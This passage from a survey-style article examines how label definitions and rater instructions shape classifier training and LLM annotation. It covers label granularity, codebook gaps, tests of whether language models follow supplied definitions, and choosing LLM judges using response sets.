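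Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow on the disputed strings without using any of those strings. Models with internal components that tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones usually followed the nesting rule. However, some of these components worked against that rule, so their presence did not explain how the models applied it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in small language models that turn statements into questions. For "My cat that is asleep has eaten", the correct question moves "has" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, here "is". The training sentences fitted both rules, but 90% were of a kind that favours the correct one. Most six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0%, although they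 differed only in their random seeds. Three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the preference for colour hardly varied between runs. A likely reason is that colour is much easier to learn than shape, while the competing rules for parentheses and questions are closer in difficulty. A developer who has trained only one network cannot tell whether another run would have learned the same rule. Training several with different seeds would show whether they label lions the same way, but they could all have learned the same wrong definition.

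### How many disputed examples are enough?

Training a network on labelled pictures where the possible definitions disagree can steer it towards one of them. In an early test, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network relied on a simple visual pattern when both the pattern and a more complex symbol predicted the label. Once the training data included misleading examples of the pattern, the network used the symbol as well.

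*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a classifier that can rely on either of two rules, each of which may disagree with some labels. Training favours the rule that makes fewer errors on the training set, and the preference switches exactly where both rules make the same number of errors.

The labels on disputed cat pictures therefore have to follow the intended definition most of the time. Suppose that 2% of the training pictures show lions and the definitions agree on everything else. If every lion is labelled "cat", the cuddle rule is wrong on 2% of the pictures and the family rule on none. But if some labellers follow everyday usage, and 60% of the lions end up labelled "not cat", the family rule is wrong on 1.2% of the pictures and the cuddle rule on only 0.8%. Training then favours the cuddle rule, and adding more lions with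 the same mixture of labels wouldn't change that.

Even correct labels may not be enough if there are too few. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule and the information needed to correct its errors. On a partly artificial benchmark, they found that networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

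Suppose the family rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the cuddle rule, and 2% of the training pictures are lions labelled "cat", which the cuddle rule gets wrong. Recording which pictures are exceptions takes about 7 bits each. With 1,000 pictures, the 20 exceptions take 140 bits, so the cuddle rule gives the shorter description overall. With 10,000 pictures, the 200 exceptions take 1,400 bits, so the family rule gives the shorter one.

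More data therefore helps only if it contains exceptions to the simpler rule, which a million more pictures of cars and cats on sofas would not. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an extreme example, with a training set of every string of zeros and ones up to length four. A rule that accepts only "01" and "0011" agrees with the intended rule on all of them, so only longer strings can show the difference. Marty and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which a larger dataset makes it worthwhile for the network to learn a complex but unreliable cue that it would not have learned from a smaller one.

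Disputed examples can also help a developer choose between trained models. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) tests this for curve fitting, using four candidate models that fit the same range of data but diverge beyond it. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, picked the model that worked best outside the range in 81% of trials. The other method compared the candidates on extra points just beyond the training range. With points from a strip 5% as long as that range, it picked the best model in 82% of trials using 25 points and in 90% using 100. A strip 20% as long raised the figure to 99%.

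Very narrow strips did worse than cross-validation, because the candidates barely differed there and noise in the labels hid the difference. If the same holds for pictures, a developer choosing between the two cat classifiers should test them on lions, where the definitions clearly conflict, before trying slightly bad-tempered house cats.

### Broad and narrow labels

A definition also determines how finely the labels divide the pictures, which researchers call label granularity. One broad label could cover the whole cat family, or separate labels could distinguish lions, lynxes and house cats. A classifier trained on narrow labels can still identify the broad category, since the probability of "cat family" is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

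In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with the labels "animal" and "vehicle" and the other with the original ten categories. They then converted the second network's answers to "animal" or "vehicle". Accuracy was 98.42% with the broad labels and 99.20% with the narrow ones, so the narrow labels removed about half of the errors.

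They then divided the same ten categories into two groups in nine other ways. One division put birds, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks on one side and planes, cars, cats and deer on the other. Accuracy with broad labels fell to 93.44%, about five percentage points lower than for animals and vehicles, although only the definition of the groups had changed. Training on the ten narrow labels raised it to 96.22%. Narrow labels improved accuracy for all ten divisions, by 0.78 to 2.78 points.

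Chen and colleagues suggest that narrow labels force a network to learn more features. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, a network can separate the two by whiskers alone, but it will fail on a cat whose whiskers are hidden. If it must also label the breed, it has to learn about ears, tails and other features, which can identify the cat when the whiskers don't show.

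Chen and colleagues found that narrow labels raised accuracy from 92.7% to nearly 95% in a test with dogs and cats from ImageNet. One of the five narrow cat classes was "tiger cat", and Kisel and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of its training pictures show tigers. If Chen and colleagues used the class unfiltered, about 5% of their "cats" were tigers, and the broad label "cat" matched neither "house cat" nor "member of the cat family".

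In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) turn the idea about extra features into a theorem. They treat a picture as a set of patches. Some patches show a feature common to the whole broad class, about as many show a feature specific to one subclass, and the rest contain noise. Hard pictures, which are absent from the training set, lack the common feature and contain some distracting patterns.

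Suppose the broad class "cat" has 20 equally frequent subclasses, one of which is "lynx". All the cats in the training set share one feature, but only one in 20 has the lynx feature. If they are all labelled "cat", the network's response to the shared feature grows about 20 times as fast as its response to the lynx feature. Once the response to the shared feature is strong enough to classify the training pictures, the loss is nearly flat, and the network almost stops learning the lynx feature. If each subclass has its own label, every picture labelled "lynx" shows both features, so the two responses grow at similar speeds.

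Hong and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained on broad labels makes very few errors on easy pictures but has a substantial error rate on hard ones, even after very long training, while the same network trained on narrow labels makes very few errors on both. The proof assumes that labels contain no mistakes, that all features are equally strong and unrelated, and that the number of subclasses is neither too small nor too large. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that leaving all hard pictures out of the training set exaggerates the effect.

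Their experiments support a more limited version of the claim. They trained networks on narrow classes of plants, animals and other organisms from the iNaturalist 2021 collection, then trained them further to sort the pictures into 11 broad groups. The error rate fell as the number of narrow classes rose to about 1,000, but increased again when the classes were narrower still. Random subclasses gave the worst results. In a second experiment, with ImageNet, accuracy also rose with the number of narrow classes. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that broad labels were already enough for a large share of the pictures, so the gain may come from a small set of hard ones.

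The narrow labels also have to match the broad question. In the iNaturalist experiment, Hong and colleagues made some of the narrow classes automatically, by grouping similar pictures. These classes worked much better when each was kept within one broad group than when it could contain pictures from several. Species labels should help a network learn the family definition of "cat", but they would be little help in learning which cats one would cuddle, since the sofa cat and the feral cat have the same species label. For that definition, labels such as "relaxed" and "hissing" would be more useful than a longer list of species.

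### When narrow labels get in the way

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found cases in which narrow labels reduced accuracy on the broad question. They explain this by splitting the loss for narrow labels into two parts. Suppose a picture is labeled "Persian" and the network gives 30% to Persian cats, 40% to Siamese cats and 30% to dogs. The loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. "Cat" gets 70% in total, so the loss on the broad question, "cat or dog", is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The remaining 0.85 is a penalty for confusing the two breeds, which doesn't matter for the broad question.

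With little training data, this extra penalty can help by steering the network towards features that also work on new pictures. With more data or a smaller network, it can make the network use capacity on distinctions that are irrelevant to the broad question. In tests with small networks on handwritten Japanese characters, narrow labels gave better accuracy with small training sets, and broad labels gave better accuracy with large ones.

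Whether narrow labels help depends on how the categories are grouped. Telling animals from vehicles doesn't require separating cats from dogs, and on this task a small network trained on narrow labels never did better than one trained on broad labels. When Pirovano and colleagues put cats and trucks in one group and dogs and cars in the other, the network had to separate cats from dogs, and narrow labels consistently helped.

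Chen and colleagues did find a gain from narrow labels in classifying animals against vehicles, but their network had 11 million adjustable numbers, far more than most of those in Pirovano and colleagues' tests. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the advantage of narrow labels changed again in AlexNet, the largest network that Pirovano and colleagues tried, and they don't explain why. Mistakes in the narrow labels also matter. When Chen and colleagues randomised each narrow label within its broad group with a probability of 10%, the gain of 0.78 points became a loss of 0.30, although every broad label was still correct.

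Some users want broad and narrow answers from the same classifier. In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020) showed bird photographs to 50 people and asked which label best described each bird. They chose the species 36.4% of the time, the biological family 30.4%, the order (a broader group than family) 29.2%, and none of these 4%. People who knew more about birds tended to choose narrower labels.

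Chang and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the order and the family of a bird. Weighting the family labels more heavily improved its predictions of the order, but weighting the order labels more heavily worsened its predictions of the family. They therefore reserved a separate set of features for each level. The classifier for broad labels could also use the features learned for narrow ones, but training it did not change those features.

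Very broad labels can still help a network group objects as people do. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on ImageNet pictures with between two and 64 classes, mostly derived from the internal features of other networks. They compared the results with 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. A network trained on eight broad classes matched these judgments better than one trained on the usual 1,000, doing so for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object.

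This is compatible with the result from Hong and colleagues, who measured accuracy on a classification task. Mehta and Bonner measured whether a network finds the same objects similar as people do, and they accept that recognising particular kinds of object requires narrower distinctions. The choice of broad classes also mattered. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values, such as brightness and contrast, matched human brain activity less well than an untrained network did. Networks trained on eight classes that combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor matched human similarity judgments better than those trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Size and setting also help separate a cuddle cat from a lion, but the study did not test whether these networks could tell such animals apart.

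## Does the written definition reach the labels and the model?

A definition of "cat" reaches an image classifier only through the people who label its training pictures, and they may interpret it differently than its author intended. A language model can receive the definition directly in its prompt, but it has already learned an everyday sense of "cat" and may apply that instead.

### The question that raters answer

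Parrish and colleagues studied how labels change with the question. They began with a contest in which ten people looked for labels that seemed wrong in Open Images, a collection of about nine million photographs with mostly machine-made labels. The contest covered 23 labels, such as "bird", "child" and "physician", and produced 10,668 distinct picture-label pairs. For each pair, 19 paid raters in the United States, Canada and India said whether the label applied, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure".

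A one-word label leaves much of its category undefined. Raters disagreed or were unsure whether "bird" covers a painting of a bird, a sports team's mascot or a whole roast chicken. Other pictures didn't show a fact the raters needed, such as whether the people in white coats were physicians. "Unsure" was the most common answer for about a fifth of the pairs.

Other raters then judged 8,326 of the pairs, mostly those where the first group was badly split or an image classifier had disagreed with its majority. This time, 14 raters per pair saw a machine's answer and said whether it was correct. Parrish and colleagues converted these replies into yes-or-no answers about the label itself. They called a pair a clear yes or a clear no if at least 66% of raters gave that answer, and ambiguous otherwise.

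The result changed for 35.8% of the pairs. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and the rest moved into or out of the ambiguous group. Chance accounts for some of this. If 70% of all possible raters would accept a label, a panel of 19 would reach the 66% mark about 67% of the time and a panel of 14 about 58% of the time. The two panels would therefore give different results for 47% of such pairs, even if they answered the same question.

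However, 2,184 of the 2,979 changes were towards "yes", which chance explains poorly. Something about the second task made people readier to accept a label. The wording may have been the cause, but the second group also saw a machine's answer, had read guidelines on seven kinds of machine error and included no Canadians. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

Parrish and colleagues also estimated how much each source of ambiguity contributed. After they allowed for differences between individual raters, the task alone explained 7.9% of the remaining variation in answers, the label 5.7% and the rater's country 1.0%. Country could still matter a lot for a particular picture. For one artistic depiction of a bird, 92% of American raters accepted the label, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

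### Describing a dog and judging it

People may also apply the same words differently when the answer has consequences. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or an aggressive look in a dog.

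For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing about the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting any item with at least one of the features as a breach. In the rule condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. If people applied rules mechanically, both conditions would produce the same labels.

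People were less likely to find a breach when they knew they were judging one. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Individual items differed significantly between the conditions for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. This rose to 63.3% among contested meals, where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

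A gap of this size matters most near the boundary. Suppose the share of people who find a breach is always 15 points lower in the rule condition than in the factual condition. A dog that 90% of people describe as aggressive would still break the rule by majority vote, but a dog that between 50% and 65% describe as aggressive would not.

Part of the gap could be simple arithmetic. If people wrongly tick each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of them will tick at least one of three, and the factual condition counts every such slip as a breach. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the factual condition, which this arithmetic can't explain. (The comparison of features is not entirely independent of the main result, because people in the rule condition chose features to justify a judgment they had already made.)

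People in the rule condition also knew more about the situation, so Balagopalan and colleagues added a third condition in which they asked the factual questions but explained the purpose, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. The answers still differed from those in the rule condition for all four rules. For meals and dogs, the explanation did not significantly change the factual answers.

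*Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration* (Zhang, Lee and Chen, 2023) quotes Balagopalan and colleagues on the cause. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a mistaken finding that someone broke a rule may harm that person, whereas a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world.

When Balagopalan and colleagues trained networks on each set of labels, the difference carried over to the networks' answers. Networks trained on the factual labels predicted people's judgments about the rules less well, and they found more breaches than people did in all four settings. The loss of performance was at least comparable to the effect of factors that developers usually worry about more, such as dataset size. A landlord who bought a detector of aggressive-looking dogs and treated every detection as a breach would turn away more dogs than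 people applying the same rule would.

Whether those extra breaches are errors depends on what the rule is for. Balagopalan and colleagues use human judgments about the rule as the standard. Someone who wanted to enforce the rule strictly might prefer the factual labels, but would still have to make that choice deliberately, because the written rule is the same in both cases.

### Written rules and neighbouring classes

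In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, labellers sorted webcam pictures of Mount Fuji into Perfect, Clear, Cloudy and Obscured, with a fifth class for unusable frames. They had written rules but still confused neighbouring classes. When the project's reference annotator had called a frame Cloudy, 59% of the other labellers' votes were for Obscured and only 21% for Cloudy. When the annotator had chosen Perfect, 31% of the votes were for Clear.

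Labellers favoured Obscured by nearly three to one, which hesitation near the boundary probably would not explain. As a group, they seem to have placed the boundary between Cloudy and Obscured differently from the reference, and the wording of the rules allowed both placements. Overall, their votes matched the reference class 49.1% of the time. Merging Perfect with Clear, and Cloudy with Obscured, raised this to 90.2%, so people mostly agree on the boundary that remains.

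The reference annotator changed 54% of their own labels on a second pass, but this figure is harder to interpret. The paper does not explain how the team chose the 232 frames, so they may have been unusually difficult. Only 161 of them received one of the four visibility classes both times. If the 54% includes the other 71, as seems likely, only about 54 of the 161 (roughly a third) moved from one visibility class to another. The merged category stayed the same for 89% of the 161.

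Networks trained on the labellers' votes showed the same pattern. With the full pool of 14,049 labelled frames, the best version matched new votes on the exact class 71.0% of the time and on the merged category 89.7% of the time. The 71.0% figure is not comparable with the 49.1% for people, because the two sets of frames contain different shares of each class. The project suggests that labellers could instead estimate visibility from 0 to 100, so that developers could set the class boundaries afterwards. They could then move a boundary without new labels, though frames close to it would remain uncertain.

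### Four definitions of "protest"

Sometimes the intended definition never reaches the labels because nobody wrote it down. Social scientists who label texts normally use a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to treat difficult cases. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the codebooks of four projects that record protests, ACE, ACLED, CAMEO and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC):

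| Event | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters use violence | Protest | Not a protest | "Riot", a type of protest | Protest |
| Workers strike | Protest | Not a protest | A type of protest | Not recorded |
| People gather to support a policy | Not mentioned | Not a protest | "Diplomatic cooperation" | "Rally" |
| One person protests | Too few people | Too few people | Implicitly a protest | No minimum size |

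A news report of young people smashing shop windows in anger can therefore be labeled a protest in one dataset and not in another, and neither label is a mistake, because the definitions serve different purposes. For instance, a researcher studying whether peaceful crowds encourage others to speak out needs to exclude riots, while one studying public disorder needs to include them.

Human labellers who are given only the word "protest" tend to ask whether strikes count or how many people must attend, so the researcher has to decide. A language model usually answers without asking. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure" because the labels look plausible and nothing shows that the definition is missing. Their examples of published work that left out a definition include one of their own earlier studies, which asked a model whether police had failed to intervene but did not define "intervene".

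A more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 documents in a world where peaceful protests slightly raise an outcome and violent ones strongly lower it. The researcher wants to measure the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence. A language model labels every document with some errors, and experts label 1,000 of them exactly as the codebook prescribes. A statistical correction uses the experts' labels to remove the bias from the model's errors.

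When the codebook excluded violence, the corrected estimate was right on average, and a more accurate model made it more precise. The estimate was wrong when the codebook didn't mention violence, however accurate the model was, because the experts' labels had the same gap.

The argument assumes that a complete codebook gives every document one correct label, and Halterman and Keith set aside texts that are truly ambiguous. They suggest that a codebook is complete when two experts, working separately and using only the codebook, agree almost perfectly. The Mount Fuji annotator did not agree that closely with their own earlier labels. Perhaps no written rule can pass this test for categories that divide a continuous range.

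### Finding the definition and using it

Even a complete definition is useless if the model disregards it. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, designed tests for this and ran them on small open language models. The tests use a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories such as "riot" and "assassination". These were the results for Mistral-7B and Llama-8B:

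| Test | What a model that uses the codebook should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present a definition copied from the codebook | Name the category it defines | Good |
| Add a rule that a category does not apply to texts about elephants | Reject the category only if the text also mentions elephants | Poor |
| Replace the category names with "LABEL_1" and so on | Label the texts as well as before | Worse than before |
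| Swap the names, so that each has another category's definition | Follow the definitions | Worse than before |

The elephant test has four versions, because the extra rule can be present or absent and the text can include a sentence about elephants or not. A model passes only if it answers all four correctly, so it can't pass by always ignoring elephants or by always reacting to them.

The first test shows that the models could find a definition in a long prompt, but they often failed to apply it to a new text and relied partly on the category's name. In a separate collection of sentences from party manifestos, Mistral-7B labelled a sentence favouring education spending as support for welfare, though the codebook specifically excluded education from that category. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the Pakistani codebook, Mistral-7B did better with the category names alone than with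 names and definitions.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, carried out a larger version of the swap. Suppose that the definition of a riot appears under the name "assassination". A model that follows the definitions should label a report of a riot "assassination", while one that goes by the names should label it "riot". They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each of three collections, with ten different rearrangements of the definitions:

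| Texts | Matched the definition | Matched the original label | Random guess would match the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, 8 labels | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, 12 labels | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos, 49 labels | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |

The answers matched the new definitions about as often as random guesses would. Most of the rest matched neither the new definition nor the original. This was most common with the Pakistani reports, at 65% of the answers. With the definitions correctly placed, the same model scored about 0.55 on those reports on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The swap therefore changed many of the model's answers, but seldom to the label that the new definition required.

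This helps explain an apparently opposite finding. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) concludes that language models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, because their performance drops significantly when the definitions are swapped or corrupted. The drop shows that definitions influence the answers, but performance would also drop if the altered definitions merely confused the model. The paper does include an example of a model following a definition exactly, choosing whichever label was paired with the definition of "neutral". Models may differ in how closely they follow definitions, or a definition of "neutral" may be easier to follow than one of "riot".

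The instruction to call a riot an assassination is also odd, and a human labeller might take it for a misprint. Mishra and colleagues note that their test covers new pairings of names and definitions, but not new category boundaries. A developer who wants "cat" to mean only cats one would cuddle is moving a boundary, which conflicts less with the everyday meaning. The models also did poorly on the elephant test, which is closer to this case because it adds one exception and leaves the rest of the category unchanged.

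### Further training and examples

Training a language model further on texts that people have labelled can bring its answers closer to those labels without making it follow a written definition more closely. In Halterman and Keith's experiment, such training raised Mistral-7B's F1 score on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82, but the higher score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to apply the codebook. Mishra and colleagues repeated the swap after such training, with two models and three collections. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six combinations, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the supplied definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2.0 points, and fell in two.

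So the extra training taught the models to reproduce people's labels, much as training does with an image classifier. If the labellers had departed from the written rules, a model trained this way would probably do the same, and its score against their labels would improve. A researcher who later changes a definition would also need new labels, because editing the prompt may have little effect.

A new definition can have more effect when the examples in the prompt follow it too. Mishra and colleagues gave models the codebook along with labeled texts similar to the one being classified. The models adopted a new arrangement much more often when both the definitions and the example labels followed it than when the examples kept their old labels. Examples also raised ordinary accuracy, but this had little to do with the codebook. On the two collections with large gains, a simple program that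 copied the most common label among the nearest examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

### Whether newer models do better

These swap and elephant tests used models with seven or eight billion parameters, all released by 2024. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models and the three researchers used the same codebooks to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

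In the seven studies where people agreed most, agreement among people averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B agreed with them at a level between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement among people was only 0.28, and the same 12 models agreed with them at a level between 0.29 and 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models label texts about as reliably as attentive people do.

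High agreement doesn't prove that a model follows the definition, because people and models might share an everyday sense of a word. More informative is a second experiment, in which Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a study of whether texts discuss an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed better with people, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Agreement fell for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from 2024.

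The improvement among people may be exaggerated, since the researchers wrote the new instructions themselves and then relabelled texts they had already seen. The models had only the new instructions to work from, so their improvement is better evidence that a written definition can change a model's answers in the intended direction. But this evidence comes from a single codebook, and the experiment did not test a definition that conflicts with the everyday meaning of its label. Newer models probably follow definitions better than the small models of 2024 did, but a swap or elephant test would be needed to show how far they do so when there is such a conflict.

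Better models also can't follow an instruction that the codebook doesn't contain. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the three people as on texts where the people were unanimous. A researcher can use such disagreement to find gaps in a codebook, but only when the models fill those gaps differently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 12 documents with the reference label "credit-sharing" that one model had labelled "credit-claiming". A Llama model also labelled eight of them "credit-claiming", which suggests a fault in the codebook or the reference labels rather than in one model.

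## What is lost when a person or a language model must pick one answer?

Even with a clear codebook, a labeller can find two labels reasonable for the same text. Most labelling tasks still use forced choice, in which the labeller must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for every option the labeller finds reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a response set in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They show what forced choice hides and how it can lead a developer to choose the wrong language model for a rating job.

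Suppose 100 people label a photograph, and 70 choose "cat" while 30 choose "dog". Perhaps 70 see only a cat and 30 see only a dog, or all 100 think either label is acceptable and 70 happened to click "cat". The votes are the same in both cases, so a soft label made from them cannot distinguish people who disagree from people who agree that the picture is unclear. The duck and rabbit experiment by Hu and colleagues has the same limitation. People who saw both animals in a picture still had to name one, so the fitted curve combines what they saw with how they chose.

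### From opinions to votes

Guerdan and colleagues describe a vote in three steps. Each labeller starts with a set of options that seem reasonable, which for a yes-or-no question is "yes", "no" or both. An error, such as misreading the text, may then change that set. Finally, a labeller whose set contains both options picks one of them with some probability. In matrix form:

votes = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of labellers with each set, E gives the probability that an error turns one set into another, and F gives the probability that each set leads to each answer. People who accept only one answer always give it, so the only unknown in F for this question is how often people who accept both answers say "yes".

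Suppose that labellers decide whether a comment is toxic and nobody makes an error. Of the labellers, 40% find only "yes" reasonable, 20% find only "no" reasonable, and 40% accept both. The table compares two habits among those who accept both:

| | They say "yes" 10% of the time | They say "yes" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "yes" | 40% + 4% = 44% | 40% + 36% = 76% |
| Majority verdict | Not toxic | Toxic |
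| Labellers who find "yes" reasonable | 80% | 80% |
| Labellers who find "no" reasonable | 60% | 60% |

The majority verdict flips although nobody's opinion has changed. (The last two rows total more than 100% because people who accept both answers count in each.) Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a habit of this kind, in which people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule has been broken. Errors can also move the vote. If a tenth of the people who accept only "no" misread the comment and accept only "yes" instead, the vote for "yes" rises by two points in both columns. More careful labellers would remove that shift but not the effect of the habit.

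A researcher can't infer people's opinions from their votes alone. A 44% vote for "yes" also fits a group in which 44% accept only "yes", 56% accept only "no" and nobody accepts both. The share who find "yes" reasonable could be anything from 44% to 100%, and hiring more labellers would only make the 44% figure more precise. Knowing how people who accept both answers choose between them wouldn't be enough either. If they say "yes" half the time, the same vote fits both the group above and one in which 80% accept both, 4% accept only "yes" and 16% accept only "no".

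Guerdan and colleagues prove that the votes determine the opinions only if the task is "fully specified", which requires a separate answer for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible sets but only two answers. Adding a third answer, "maybe", solves this if labellers are instructed to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. With ten categories there are 1,023 possible sets, so letting labellers tick as many categories as they like is more practical.

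### Choosing a language model as judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge, meaning that it rates the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. They usually choose the judge whose ratings agree best with human ratings on a set of test items. Forced choice can make this comparison favour the wrong model. Take the toxic comment again, with the cautious habit among the people, and two imaginary judges. The judges' percentages describe repeated answers from the same model:

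| | Only "yes" reasonable | Only "no" reasonable | Both reasonable | Votes for "yes" | Find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Judge B | 44% | 56% | 0% | 44% | 44% |

Judge A has exactly the same opinions as the people but usually says "yes" when both answers seem reasonable. Judge B never accepts both answers, but its votes match the people's perfectly, so it scores higher in the usual comparison. Suppose a website wants to hide every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Judge A would correctly hide this comment, but Judge B would leave it up.

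To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues assembled 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is fluent or whether one sentence follows from another. Every item had at least three human ratings. The researchers asked each language model to rate items in both formats, ten times per item.

But the human ratings were all forced choices, so nobody knew which other answers those people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues therefore assumed a value for β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxicity example, β is 36/56, or 64%, with the cautious habit and 4/24, or 17%, with the other habit. Adding β times the "no" votes to the "yes" votes gives the share who find "yes" reasonable, which is 80% in both cases.

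Guerdan and colleagues could estimate β directly for the language models, which had answered in both formats. For summary fluency, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across three models. They then tried values of β for people across the range they had found in the models. For each value, they chose a judge by its agreement with people and tested how well it filtered out unwanted outputs and estimated how common a property is.

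In the latest version of their study, which covers nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. The typical loss was smaller. In one task about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge that scored best on a standard forced-choice measure was also best at estimating how common the property was.

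Other tasks produced large reversals. An earlier version of the study, with eight models, ranked Mistral Small first for toxicity under response sets but seventh under forced choice. The study's code repository now gives a milder example, in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice. For summary fluency, one forced-choice measure in the earlier version selected GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This calculation assumed people never accept both answers, so the reversal came entirely from how the models chose.

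Comparing the full spread of votes generally worked better than comparing only the most common answers. The best measure of this kind, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, performed similarly to the response-set method until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Developers who already have forced-choice data may not need to collect all of it again. With 100 ratings collected in both formats, the researchers could estimate the habit and choose judges almost as well as with complete information.

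These results depend heavily on the assumed human opinions. The experiments use one value of β for every item in a task, but β can vary between items even when people's habit stays the same. If 10% of people accept only "yes", 80% accept only "no" and 10% accept both, the cautious habit gives a β of 9/89, or about 10%, compared with 64% for the first comment. The response-set method also has an advantage because both test jobs define success by response sets. A developer who wants to predict a human moderator's single verdict should compare judges on forced choices.

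Guerdan and colleagues reply in effect that the person who uses the judge should decide how to treat unclear cases. A children's website might hide any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a political forum might hide only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. Response sets allow either policy. Forced choice mixes the labellers' own policy into the data before the user can choose one, though it may take labellers less effort than considering every option.

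### Opposite labels for borderline rules

Language models can give firm and contradictory answers when both options have some support. Rhodes (2026) tested this in *Not Self-Decidable*, using rules that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might have to follow. Ordinary code can check some conditions in these rules, such as whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days. Others need judgment, such as whether the conflict was "material". The models had to label each condition "decidable" or "judgment".

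The test used 832 conditions from six collections, two of which had obvious answers. The others came from the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a working AI agent and a set of artificial rules with known labels. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every condition. Rhodes measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For each pair of models, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the obvious collections and between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA.

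GPT-4o and Llama disagreed most. Their published totals imply the following counts for the 231 conditions:

| | Llama: "decidable" | Llama: "judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: "decidable" | 39 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: "judgment" | 106 | 84 |

The two models gave different labels to 108 conditions, almost half. In 106 of these cases, Llama answered "decidable" and GPT-4o answered "judgment". Llama answered "judgment" for only two of GPT-4o's 41 "decidable" conditions. If the models had labelled the conditions independently at the same overall rates, it would have done so for about 15. The models seem to have ranked the conditions in a similar order but used different thresholds for "decidable". Their kappa of 0.20 is close to the maximum of about 0.23 for two models that use the labels at such different rates.

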